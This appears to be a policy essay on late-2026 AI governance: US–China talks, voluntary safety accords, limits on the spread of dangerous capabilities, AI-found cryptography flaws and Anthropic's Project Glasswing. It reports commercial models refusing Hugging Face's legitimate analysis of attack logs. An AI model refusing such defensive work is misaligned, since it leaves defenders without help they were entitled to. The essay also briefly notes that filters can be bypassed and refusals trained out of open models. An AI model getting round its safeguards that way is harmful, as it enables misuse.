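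In the terms of Gan's game, sabotage is a harsher response to a breakout than restarting research. If it left a cheat that monitors caught with 0.6 instead of 1.0, the necessary window would drop from 6.89 months to about 5.6, and the agreement would last a little over two years instead of 19 months. Sabotage might also deter cheating when a race is so dangerous that nobody believes the threat to restart. This arithmetic leaves out the risk of war, which is the reason Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt the idea.

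States also have to see a rival's progress well enough to know when to act. Otherwise, a government might miss a dangerous project or attack one that was years from success. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that states already have the means and the motive to sabotage each other's AI projects, whether or not anyone adopts the doctrine. They propose that states make the situation safer by agreeing in advance which responses follow which provocations, and by building data centres away from cities.

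That is a reasonable answer as long as frontier AI needs a few enormous, visible sites. It gets weaker as capabilities spread, because saboteurs have more targets to find and can't destroy every copy of a downloaded model.

### What governments and companies have agreed

None of the measures in force by early December 2026 limits how fast anyone develops AI.

| Measure | Does it limit speed? | Does anyone outside check compliance? |
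|---|---|---|
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | No | No |
| US–China understanding on military AI | No | No |
| White House Accord | No | Yes, auditors check each company's safety controls |
| Paris Call | No | In part, through outside testing "where appropriate" |
| OpenAI's proposed capability limits | Yes, if companies adopt them | Not settled |

The US–China measures began with a summit in Washington in September, which ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). The two governments did agree to hold a regular dialogue and set up a channel for serious AI incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). Berkowitz (2026) found it unclear which incidents would count, in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. By mid-November, public statements still didn't cover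 who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

The channel could stop one country from mistaking the other's accident for an attack. It can't expose a breakout, because the country breaking out would have to report itself. The dialogue has more potential because it could lead to the common tests that inspectors would need if the countries ever agreed on a limit. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two sides to share ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

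Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). The understanding covers how armed forces use AI but does not limit AI capabilities. It would also be hard to verify, since an outsider who sees a missile launch can't tell whether a person approved it.

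The two leaders disagree about going further. In Shenzhen, Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported much the same split earlier in Washington. The United States tightened its chip controls in the week of the Shenzhen meeting, and Bessent said American labs had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. The leaders are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

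The White House Accord, which six American companies signed in September, provides for more checking, in four layers (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and for signs that they don't do what their developers intend. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again, and an independent committee of the board oversees the results.

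The Accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", while Amodei told reporters it was only a start (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety (The Straits Times, 2026, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*).

Gan estimates how much audits could help if they led companies to do more safety work but didn't stop them from racing. If every company raised safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. Because the danger was lower, companies would speed up, raising capability research from 50% of their computing power to 75%. With the same safety effort and a common rule on speed, the probability of catastrophe would be 4%. These figures don't measure how well audits work. The Accord doesn't require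 companies to publish audit results, so a company can't use them to learn whether its rivals are holding back.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, from November, has a wider membership and vaguer terms. Its signatories are six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), they promised some outside testing and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign, so even if the Call had set a common limit, it would not have covered some of the most important developers.

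Only OpenAI's proposal would restrict progress directly. On November 30, its leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that labs agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise that limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that the suggested measure is perplexity, which tracks how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is about as uncertain of the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words.

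Anthropic's Jared Kaplan answered four days later, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), by publishing the company's figures and offering to collaborate. But Kaplan argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A limit on perplexity would also push labs towards reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success. That training can make a model much better at writing software or carrying out a cyberattack without improving its prediction of ordinary text, so a lab could stay within the limit while its models became more dangerous. A limit on total computing power would cover both kinds of training, and inspectors could check it by monitoring chips. But governments would have to keep lowering that limit as methods improved.

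## Keeping particular dangerous capabilities from spreading

Even if the United States and China agreed on a limit and kept to it, a terrorist group could still use any model a company had already released. Supporters of capability nonproliferation want to keep a few abilities, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon or hack a power grid, away from terrorists, criminals and small hostile states.

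Keeping dangerous capabilities from spreading doesn't require any country to stay ahead. A Chinese lab could catch up with OpenAI without making terrorists more dangerous, as long as both companies restricted access to those capabilities. Some supporters want the restrictions to last indefinitely, while others would settle for a year or two.

### Frontier targets and fixed-capability targets

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), AI policy researcher Helen Toner distinguishes two kinds of policy target. A frontier target concerns the most advanced systems of the day. Those systems need ever larger clusters of chips, so a government that wants to limit who can build them only has to watch a few enormous sites. A fixed-capability target concerns a set level of ability, such as being able to help a novice attack the American power grid. The first model to reach that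 level may be extremely expensive, but the price of matching it then drops quickly.

Whether a policy works can depend on whom it is meant to stop. Toner thinks chip export controls could realistically reduce the number of countries able to train frontier models, but calls them useless for stopping someone with eight chips in a basement.

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why the price falls. Each dollar buys more computing power every year, and better methods need less of it to reach the same performance. Training a program to classify images with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect, because more people can afford a given level of performance. They also describe a performance effect, in which the same improvements let the biggest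 spenders reach levels that nobody had reached before.

A company can therefore keep its lead for years while everything it could do three years ago spreads to anyone who wants it.

### How a $100 million ability gets cheap

Suppose a dangerous ability takes $100 million of computing power to reach today. After t years the price is

$100 million / (s × h)^t

where s is the yearly gain from better methods and data, and h is the yearly gain in chip performance per dollar. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts h at 1.49 since 2023.

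The value of s is much less certain. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a blog post revised in February 2026, quotes three estimates of roughly three to four. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two to six, from a 2024 study. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of ten, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between two and 50. Its estimate includes the later stages of training, which most estimates leave out. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks at the model that reached each level of ability with the least training compute, and gets 60 or 16, depending on the method of averaging.

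| Years from now | Price if s = 3 | Price if s = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | $100 million |
| 1 | $22 million | $6.7 million |
| 2 | $5 million | $450,000 |
| 3 | $1.1 million | $30,000 |
| 4 | $250,000 | $2,000 |

A group with $1 million to spend could afford the ability after about three years at the slower rate and after 20 months at the faster one. Across Epoch AI's full range, the wait would be between about 13 months and a little over four years.

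The prices cover only computing power. A small group would also need data and people who know how to train a model, and neither gets cheaper at the same rate. Prices could also fall more slowly as the necessary training run shrinks. Epoch AI describes an experiment in which switching from an older design to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing power needed by a factor of 6.3 in a tiny training run and 26 in one 30 times larger. If most improvements work like that, they help small budgets less than large ones. Much of the recent progress may also come from better training data, including answers generated by stronger models, which would be unavailable to a group without access to those models.

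But a group doesn't have to train a model if somebody else posts the weights. According to Barnett (2026) in *The Closing Window*, training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a cluster of a few chips can run it. Epoch AI found in 2025 that a gaming chip costing less than $2,500 could run models as good as the best of six to 12 months earlier. It cautioned that developers often tune small models to the tests, so the real lag may be longer.

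Open-weight models are now only a few months behind the leading models at hacking. Britain's AI Security Institute put the lag at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. In October, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put it at six to seven months. These lags are much shorter than the years in the table, so what developers choose to release currently matters more than what small groups can afford to train.

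### Three pillars

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who proposed that states deter each other by threatening to sabotage AI projects, also have a plan for terrorists. Hendrycks and colleagues divide it into three pillars:

- Compute security: governments would treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium, with licences, records of where each chip is, inspections, and chips that shut down if somebody moves them to the wrong country.
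- Information security: companies would protect model weights and research ideas.
- AI security: companies would build safeguards into the models they offer to the public, and check who their customers are.

They want security good enough to protect model weights from terrorists and from employees who believe all AI should be free, but they don't try to keep the weights from China. Security good enough to stop a superpower's spies could take years, they argue, and would drive away the many Chinese researchers at American labs. They also propose an international ban on releasing the weights of any model that matches an expert virologist.

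The first pillar depends on computing power being the main source of ability. Hendrycks and colleagues support this with a correlation of more than 95% between the computing power used to train a model and its scores on standard tests. The correlation is good evidence that a large cluster makes a better model than a small one at any given time. But the cluster needed for a particular ability can still shrink every year, which is the problem with trying to keep a fixed capability from spreading.

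### The measures and what defeats them

Three of the six measures below stop working as soon as someone releases the weights of an equally capable model.

| Measure | What defeats it | Does it survive open release? |
|---|---|---|
| Securing weights | A spy, an insider, or another lab doing the same work | No |
| Gated access with identity checks | False identities, or a less strict provider | No |
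| Safeguards on hosted models | Requests that get past the filters | No |
| Leaving hazardous data out of training | Someone adding the data later | Partly |
| Withholding findings | Someone else making the same discovery | Until the open model can make the discovery itself |
| Screening DNA orders | A supplier that doesn't screen | Yes |

A company can secure model weights by limiting access to staff who need it and checking their backgrounds. But a single failure may be permanent, because even the largest open models take up only about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Barnett, who works at MIRI, points out that a developer that had deleted a dangerous model might still be unable to convince other countries that no copy was left, and concludes that governments should prevent the training of such models. Nonproliferation would then depend again on limits at the frontier, which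 are easier to enforce.

Gated access lets some people use an ability that a company withholds from everyone else. In September 2026, OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level in cybersecurity and that only trusted testers would get its strongest cyber abilities at first, as Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported. Under the scheme proposed by Hendrycks and colleagues, a virologist could get access by proving a legitimate need, which an anonymous new user could not do. Companies could also cut off anyone who misused the access. The 24,000 fraudulent accounts that Anthropic reported in February suggest that a determined organisation can get past ordinary account checks, though they belonged to an industrial operation with far more resources than most criminals have.

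Safeguards on hosted models include training a model to refuse, scanning requests and answers, and interrupting the model when it starts on a forbidden subject. Hendrycks and colleagues cite systems that withstood tens of thousands of attempts to bypass their safeguards before one succeeded. They recommend several imperfect layers, so that one catches what another misses. If three layers each stopped 80% of attempts and failed independently, only 0.8% would get through. But someone who downloads an open model avoids the identity check and the company's filters in one step and can then train away the refusals, so the layers don't fail independently. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) calls the resulting risk of misuse persistent and irreversible.

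Leaving hazardous material out of training should hold up better than training a model to refuse. If a model never learned something, an attacker can't unlock it by removing a refusal. A group that has the missing documents could still train the model on them or put them in its prompt, but it would need to know which documents mattered. The method suits specialised knowledge about pathogens much better than hacking, because a model that writes excellent software has already learned most of what it needs to find flaws in it, and no developer will leave programming out.

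Physical controls work equally well whether an attacker got instructions from a closed model, an open one or a textbook. Someone planning a biological attack also needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and companies that make DNA to order can check both the customer and the sequence. However, attackers can look for a supplier that doesn't check. Physical controls also have no close equivalent for cyberattacks, where the attacker can work entirely with software and rented computers.

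American policy has so far focused on closed models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reported in August 2026 that the White House's voluntary review for cyber risks covers certain closed frontier models but apparently no open ones. This is an odd priority for nonproliferation, because a company can still add safeguards to a closed model or withdraw it after release. Defenders of open release answer that open models also protect people. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used the Chinese model GLM-5.2 to defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI.

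### Uranium that keeps shrinking

Uranium is the usual comparison because controls on it have worked fairly well. A bomb needs a substantial amount of enriched material, and enriching it takes large, specialised plants that inspectors can find. Toner asks what would have happened if the necessary amount had kept falling. Inspectors would have started with enrichment plants and ended up investigating anyone who owned a large plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would have become more intrusive and less effective.

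This could happen with AI as training runs need fewer chips. If a certain ability takes 10,000 chips to reach today, and better methods cut that number by a factor of three each year, 16 chips would be enough after about six years, even if chips didn't improve. At a factor of ten, it would take less than three years. MIRI's draft treaty is very strict, but it doesn't cover clusters that small, so it would start to miss such runs. Inspectors would then have to look for clusters the size of a small office's computer system. Barnett expects limits on computing power to become unworkable by the time one consumer chip is enough.

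In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue more broadly that AI has no bottleneck like enriched uranium, because the main techniques are well known and a rival state can match the frontier within months. A government serious about nonproliferation would have to restrict open weights first, then paid access to capable closed models, and then perhaps the movement of researchers between countries. They want supporters of nonproliferation to say in advance how far they would go. They also call the approach brittle, because a breakthrough that made training cheap could suddenly defeat it after society had spent years preparing no other defence.

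They estimate that nonproliferation can gain a few months at most. That is fair under present conditions, in which companies release open models freely. But if every capable developer withheld a particular ability, a small group would have to train its own model, which by the figures above could take one to four years. How much time nonproliferation can gain therefore depends heavily on whether governments can limit open release, one of the restrictions Kapoor and Narayanan most want to avoid.

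Their worry about escalation is stronger. At the slower rate in the table, the price falls in two years from $100 million to $5 million, an amount far more companies and universities can afford. Someone would have to check that each of them followed the rules. No government has shown that it could do this for a decade without the kind of surveillance Toner describes.

### What a delay is worth

The best models usually stay private, and open models of similar ability appear months or years later. Toner values this delay because it gives society time to prepare. She has also found that many people who call for nonproliferation mean something close to her own view when pressed. They want to hold back open releases of new abilities for a year or two, and they expect AI to advance so fast that a longer restriction would be irrelevant.

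For cyber abilities, adding a year to the present lag of about six months would triple the time defenders have. The falling price of training limits how far governments can extend the delay. If Epoch AI's best guess is right, an ability that costs $100 million today will cost $1 million in less than two years, whatever the big developers do. A delay is most useful when defenders have something definite to finish in that time, and when the ability helps attackers much more than defenders. Pilz and colleagues mention biotechnology as a likely example of such an ability, and advise governments to act early there.

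Toner limits her argument to misuse by people. She is much less confident that society could adapt to AI systems that escape human control, and thinks controls aimed at the frontier look more promising for that danger.

### A shared interest in keeping terrorists out

An American delay in releasing a model achieves little if a Chinese lab posts an equivalent one a few months later. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run an unofficial US-China dialogue on AI and national security since 2019, and members of both delegations have discussed this problem in a set of essays. Chan argues in *AI risks from non-state actors* that both countries want to prevent attacks on their own infrastructure, and proposes that they agree on common safeguards for dangerous requests, exchange information about people who try to misuse AI, and set up an emergency line. The common safeguards would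 stop attackers from choosing the less strict country. The emergency line would help if, for instance, a terrorist group disguised its attack on one country as the work of the other.

Zheng Lefeng, one of the Chinese participants, thinks the subject is easier to negotiate than most because neither country would have to restrain its own AI development. This is an advantage over the pause in Gan's game, where a country that cheats may end up in control of the most powerful AI. A country that lets terrorists obtain a weapon gains nothing comparable and may become their target.

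Companies still gain from open release because it attracts users and developers worldwide. Some of the strongest open models come from Chinese labs, so limiting open release would hurt Chinese companies considerably. Qi Haotian, another of the Chinese participants, favours limits on specific high-risk uses but warns that broad restrictions on the spread of AI could leave poorer countries further behind. A ban that covered only expert-level virology might satisfy both sides, but a ban on strong programming ability would not, because most customers want that ability.

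The nuclear precedent is only partly encouraging. Zheng credits the nuclear regime with making nuclear terrorism unacceptable to every major power, but doubts that its methods would work for AI, which is cheap, commercial and widely distributed. Michael O'Hanlon of Brookings adds that computers and biological laboratories lack the large, distinctive sites that make arms control easier, and that nobody has managed to build a verification system for the Biological Weapons Convention. Zheng thinks US–China cooperation is necessary but wants other governments to join. The first official talks on AI between the two countries, in May 2024, produced nothing substantive. The dialogue they agreed to in September 2026 gives them another chance to cooperate.

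### The cryptography findings

In the second half of 2026, AI companies had to decide what to do with discoveries that could help anyone break codes. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) came first, on July 28. The company's Mythos Preview model had found a much better attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme (a way to prove who sent a message) designed to withstand quantum computers. HAWK was a candidate in NIST's process for choosing new standards. The attack effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys, so a key meant to take 2^128 steps to break would take 2^64, about 18 billion billion times fewer.

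Anthropic published the result because no working system relied on HAWK. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, points out that anyone can check such an attack by running the code against a weakened version of the scheme and seeing whether it recovers the keys. The research took the model about 60 hours, as eSecurity Planet reported, and cost about $100,000 in usage. A small criminal group could pay that, so it was the lack of access to a good enough model that kept criminals from making such discoveries.

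VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the US government they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption already in use. They hadn't broken it, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The Trump administration asked them to pause this work. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the results. VandeHei could not establish whether all the companies complied.

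On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it on what to disclose. The statement described no immediate threat to the public and announced no pause. The companies have restricted access to the findings, won't publish their methods, and are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping with new attacks (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*).

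Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award, supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs, and that testing cryptography makes it stronger. The joint statement contains good evidence for the first point, because two competing companies independently found weaknesses within months of each other. A third lab could do the same and tell nobody. A pause in American research would leave less for spies to steal, but would also make someone else more likely to find the next weakness first.

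Withholding the methods is easier to defend than pausing the research, because a replacement for the affected cryptography already exists. NIST's post-quantum standards use different mathematics, which the new findings don't affect. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to move their systems to those standards over several years and now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. Every month of secrecy gives other organisations time to do the same. Secrecy does less for messages that a spy agency has already recorded, since changing the cryptography now doesn't protect old copies.

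Secrecy also has drawbacks for everyone outside the small group that knows. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, describes about ten days of rumours that made the situation sound far worse than it was. Knodel still thinks responsible communication sometimes means waiting. But outsiders can't check the unpublished findings the way they could check the attack on HAWK, and other researchers learn from the announcement that there is something to find.

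The case also supports part of Kapoor and Narayanan's warning about enforcement. VandeHei reports that the National Security Agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them, which amounts to secret regulation. VandeHei considers the government's handling of the encryption problem sensible, but officials are already deciding in private which models Americans may use, and they have no such power over foreign labs. If open models are as close behind closed ones in mathematics as they are in hacking, the companies' secrecy may protect these findings for less time than most organisations need to replace their cryptography.

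## Using the delay to build defences

Anthropic and OpenAI are using secrecy to gain time to replace weak cryptography. People can use the same strategy for other dangerous capabilities, accepting that these will eventually reach almost anyone and using the time before then to reduce the harm they can do. Unlike a restriction on access, a good defence still works after a capability has spread.

### The adaptation buffer

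Toner calls this interval, between a dangerous capability's first appearance and its wide availability, the adaptation buffer. During it, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. Companies can lengthen the buffer by holding back open releases, and researchers can lengthen it by forecasting capabilities so that defenders start sooner. In 2025, for example, OpenAI reported that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Toner concluded that the buffer for that ability had already begun.

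*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) sorts defences by the stage at which they interrupt harm. It defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from AI while holding fixed which capabilities exist and how far they have spread. In its scheme, somebody develops a capability, which spreads to other users. Someone then uses it dangerously, causing an initial harm that has wider effects. Controls on models act on development and spread, while adaptation acts on the later stages.

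| Step | Aim | Cyberattack on infrastructure | Engineered disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid | Make an attack harder or costlier to attempt | Countries agree to bring attackers to justice | Suppliers screen orders for synthetic DNA |
| Defend | Stop an attempt from causing the initial harm | Operators use AI to strengthen their defences and share warnings | Researchers develop vaccines that work against many strains |
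| Remedy | Limit the damage once the harm has begun | Operators keep spare systems and plans for rapid repair | Health agencies detect outbreaks early and hand out stockpiled protective equipment |

The cyber examples come from Bernardi and colleagues and the biological ones from Toner, who is not a biosecurity expert and offers them only as a sketch.

### Why defenders need a lead

Some of these measures, such as stockpiling masks or planning repairs to the power grid, don't require advanced AI, so a government can take them before any dangerous model exists. But if a new model can find software flaws that nothing else can, defenders need that model, or one like it, to find the flaws before attackers do. If its developer posts the weights on the first day, attackers and defenders start at the same time, and defenders usually have more work to do.

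Resilience therefore also depends on defenders having a lead over attackers. Defenders would have time to prepare even if an American and a Chinese lab were level, provided both labs gave them access to new models before anyone else. But if an American lab were a year ahead of China and posted its weights immediately, defenders would have no time.

The two kinds of lead are connected when a follower releases its models openly. If a careful developer reaches a capability in January and a careless one posts an equivalent model in July, defenders have at most six months to prepare. AISI found open models trailing closed ones by four to seven months, which is roughly the time defenders have for a new cyber capability. They would have longer if the careful developer had a wider lead or if the follower were persuaded to hold back.

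Defenders might also stay ahead by always using newer models than attackers have. Toner thinks this could work to some extent in some cases. Defenders would need continuing access to the best models and enough staff to act on what those models find.

### Whom a restriction delays

Withholding a model helps defenders only if it delays attackers more than it delays defenders. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models a laboratory deciding who gets an AI it has built that is useful for both attack and defence. Skilled adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can still get a similar capability by stealing the weights, distilling the model, buying access through intermediaries or using a foreign equivalent. A small organisation defending its own network often has none of these options.

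In the model, each group has a constant chance per unit of time of finding an adequate substitute. Commey's baseline rates are 0.95 a year for skilled adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, so adversaries wait an average of about 13 months and defenders about 17. Proposition 1 shows that, under restriction, adversaries have the capability for longer than defenders do whenever the adversaries' rate is higher.

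The probability that a group with access rate r finds a substitute within one year of restriction is 1 − e^(−r). At the baseline rates, that is 61% for skilled adversaries and 50% for defenders. Immediate release would raise both to 100%, adding 39 percentage points for the adversaries and 50 for the defenders. But Commey also includes opportunistic attackers, who would use a model only if it were easy to get. They have almost no substitutes, so release would add nearly 100 points for them. Restriction therefore works best against opportunistic attackers, and the case for it is much weaker if the main worry is a foreign intelligence service.

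Restrictions have already hindered defenders. When an AI agent broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company's staff needed to analyse more than 17,000 recorded attacker actions. The commercial models they tried first refused because the records contained real attack commands. The staff completed the analysis with an open model on their own computers, and Hugging Face now recommends keeping such a model ready as a backup.

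Governments can also cut off access to hosted models. Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* recounts that the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Within hours the company had disabled both for every customer, including any who relied on them for defence.

### The chance of a head start

A laboratory can instead give its model to selected defenders first and release it to everyone later. Defenders get a head start only if they deploy protection before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. Commey's Proposition 5 gives the probability of this in terms of m, the rate at which defenders deploy protection; s, the rate at which adversaries gain access; and T, the length of the window before public release.

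The chance that defenders finish during a very short interval dt around time t is m × e^(−mt) × dt. The chance that adversaries still lack the capability at that time is e^(−st). Multiplying the two and adding up every moment from 0 to T gives

chance of a head start = ∫₀ᵀ m × e^(−(m + s)t) dt = m/(m + s) × (1 − e^(−(m + s)T)).

The fraction m/(m + s) is the chance that defenders would finish before adversaries if there were no public release. The part in brackets is the chance that at least one of them finishes within the window.

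Suppose m is 2 a year, so that defenders take six months on average, while s stays at Commey's 0.95. With a six-month window, T is 0.5 and the chance is 0.678 × 0.771, or about 52%. Other values give:

| Defenders' average time to deploy | Adversaries' average time to gain access | Window | Chance of a head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 12.6 months | 3 months | 35% |
| 6 months | 12.6 months | 6 months | 52% |
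| 6 months | 12.6 months | 12 months | 64% |
| 3 months | 12.6 months | 6 months | 74% |
| 24 months | 12.6 months | 6 months | 18% |
| 6 months | 3 months | 6 months | 32% |

In the 52% case, doubling the defenders' speed would help more than doubling the window. Even an endless window would raise the chance to only 68%, because adversaries sometimes find a substitute first. A company that announces a long period of restricted access may therefore achieve little if the defenders it selects are slow.

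Nobody has measured these rates, and Commey's are illustrations. The formula also treats all the selected defenders as one and leaves out everyone they don't protect. But a defence that arrives too late for a head start can still prevent later attacks, so the other 48% of cases aren't all failures. The formula also assumes that adversaries gain access at a steady rate, which is doubtful because they all get access on the same day if somebody posts the weights of a comparable model.

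Commey's fuller comparison of release policies also includes misuse by amateurs, the benefits of open access and the drawback of being unable to recall a model. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, immediate open release with safeguards was best in 44%, giving defenders the model first in 31%, keeping the model restricted in 18%, and open release with minimal restrictions in 7%. These shares depend heavily on the ranges Commey chose and aren't probabilities, but they show that fast-moving adversaries aren't enough by themselves to justify open release.

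### Project Glasswing

Anthropic put the defender-first approach into practice on April 7, 2026. It kept Mythos Preview from the public and gave it to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare organisations. The company estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people. Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* reports that in October the company merged Glasswing with its programme for verified security professionals to form three tiers of access.

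The partners found flaws very quickly. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May 22, reports more than 10,000 flaws that the company rates as high or critical in severity. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Anthropic's own search found a flaw, now patched, in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use. An attacker could have used the flaw to run a fake bank website that looked genuine.

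Repairs were much slower in open-source software, which often depends on volunteers. Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. By May 22, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious bugs Anthropic had reported. A patch for a serious bug took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

Anthropic keeps a running count for bugs of every severity. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) quoted the May figures, which Anthropic (2026) updated on November 2.

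| Open-source findings | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Over those five months, Anthropic reported about 650 flaws a month and maintainers patched about 100. At that pace, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the reports already waiting. The backlog of real flaws is smaller, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an independent check and some of those will be false alarms. But outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of the 37,966 possible flaws, so many real ones have probably not reached maintainers yet.

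VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is harsher. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company, counted only 217 fixes, 15 more than in September. That count comes from Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings and understates the repairs. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) recorded 421 patches on the dashboard in September, so maintainers had patched about 200 more by November. In *Glasswing*, Cornelißen (2026) also concludes that VulnCheck misread some figures, and points out that outsiders can't see what partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fix in their own products.

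Garrity's complaint about the burden on maintainers has better support. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, received 45 reports through Glasswing. Nineteen of the first 34 weren't vulnerabilities, six were minor and nine still awaited a decision. Anthropic reports on its dashboard that 94.2% of the findings reviewed by outside firms were real, but this figure includes bugs that somebody had already reported or that maintainers don't intend to fix, and it excludes reports that Anthropic sent without review.

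VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws it credits to Anthropic. Garrity takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated, but the number would also be low if Glasswing worked and defenders fixed flaws before attackers could use them.

Companies that repair their own code have moved much faster. Anthropic said that Claude Security, its scanning tool for business customers, had helped patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities within three weeks of its release. In Commey's terms, m is much higher for a large company than for an overloaded volunteer.

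Two newer efforts try to help with this. Anthropic's OSS Scanner, launched in October, lets maintainers request a scan and sort through the results themselves, but it also leaves them with more of the checking (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). In July the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearing house that verifies flaws found with AI and sends them to government and infrastructure defenders. Commey notes that the announcement gave no figures for how quickly anyone fixed the flaws.

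A patch also protects nobody until users install it. In October, Poireault's magazine cited Moody's as saying that exploited vulnerabilities typically take three months to patch. If a developer needs two weeks to write a fix and users need three months to install it, those steps alone take up more than half of a six-month window.

### How long the Glasswing window lasted

In June 2026, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos Preview within six to 12 months. By September, only five months after Glasswing began, OpenAI was restricting its Astra model. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models could break into a simulated network with strong security when their safeguards were turned off. In April, Mythos Preview had been the first to complete an earlier AISI test, but that test simulated a small, weakly defended company.

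Open models took longer to catch up. If AISI's range of four to seven months applied to Mythos Preview, an open model would match it between August and November 2026. This estimate is based on typical lags rather than a direct comparison. The later dates look more likely. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the lag of the best open model, GLM-5.3, near the top of that range, and Kimi K3 was still far behind the leading American models on the cyber tests that Shen reported in late July.

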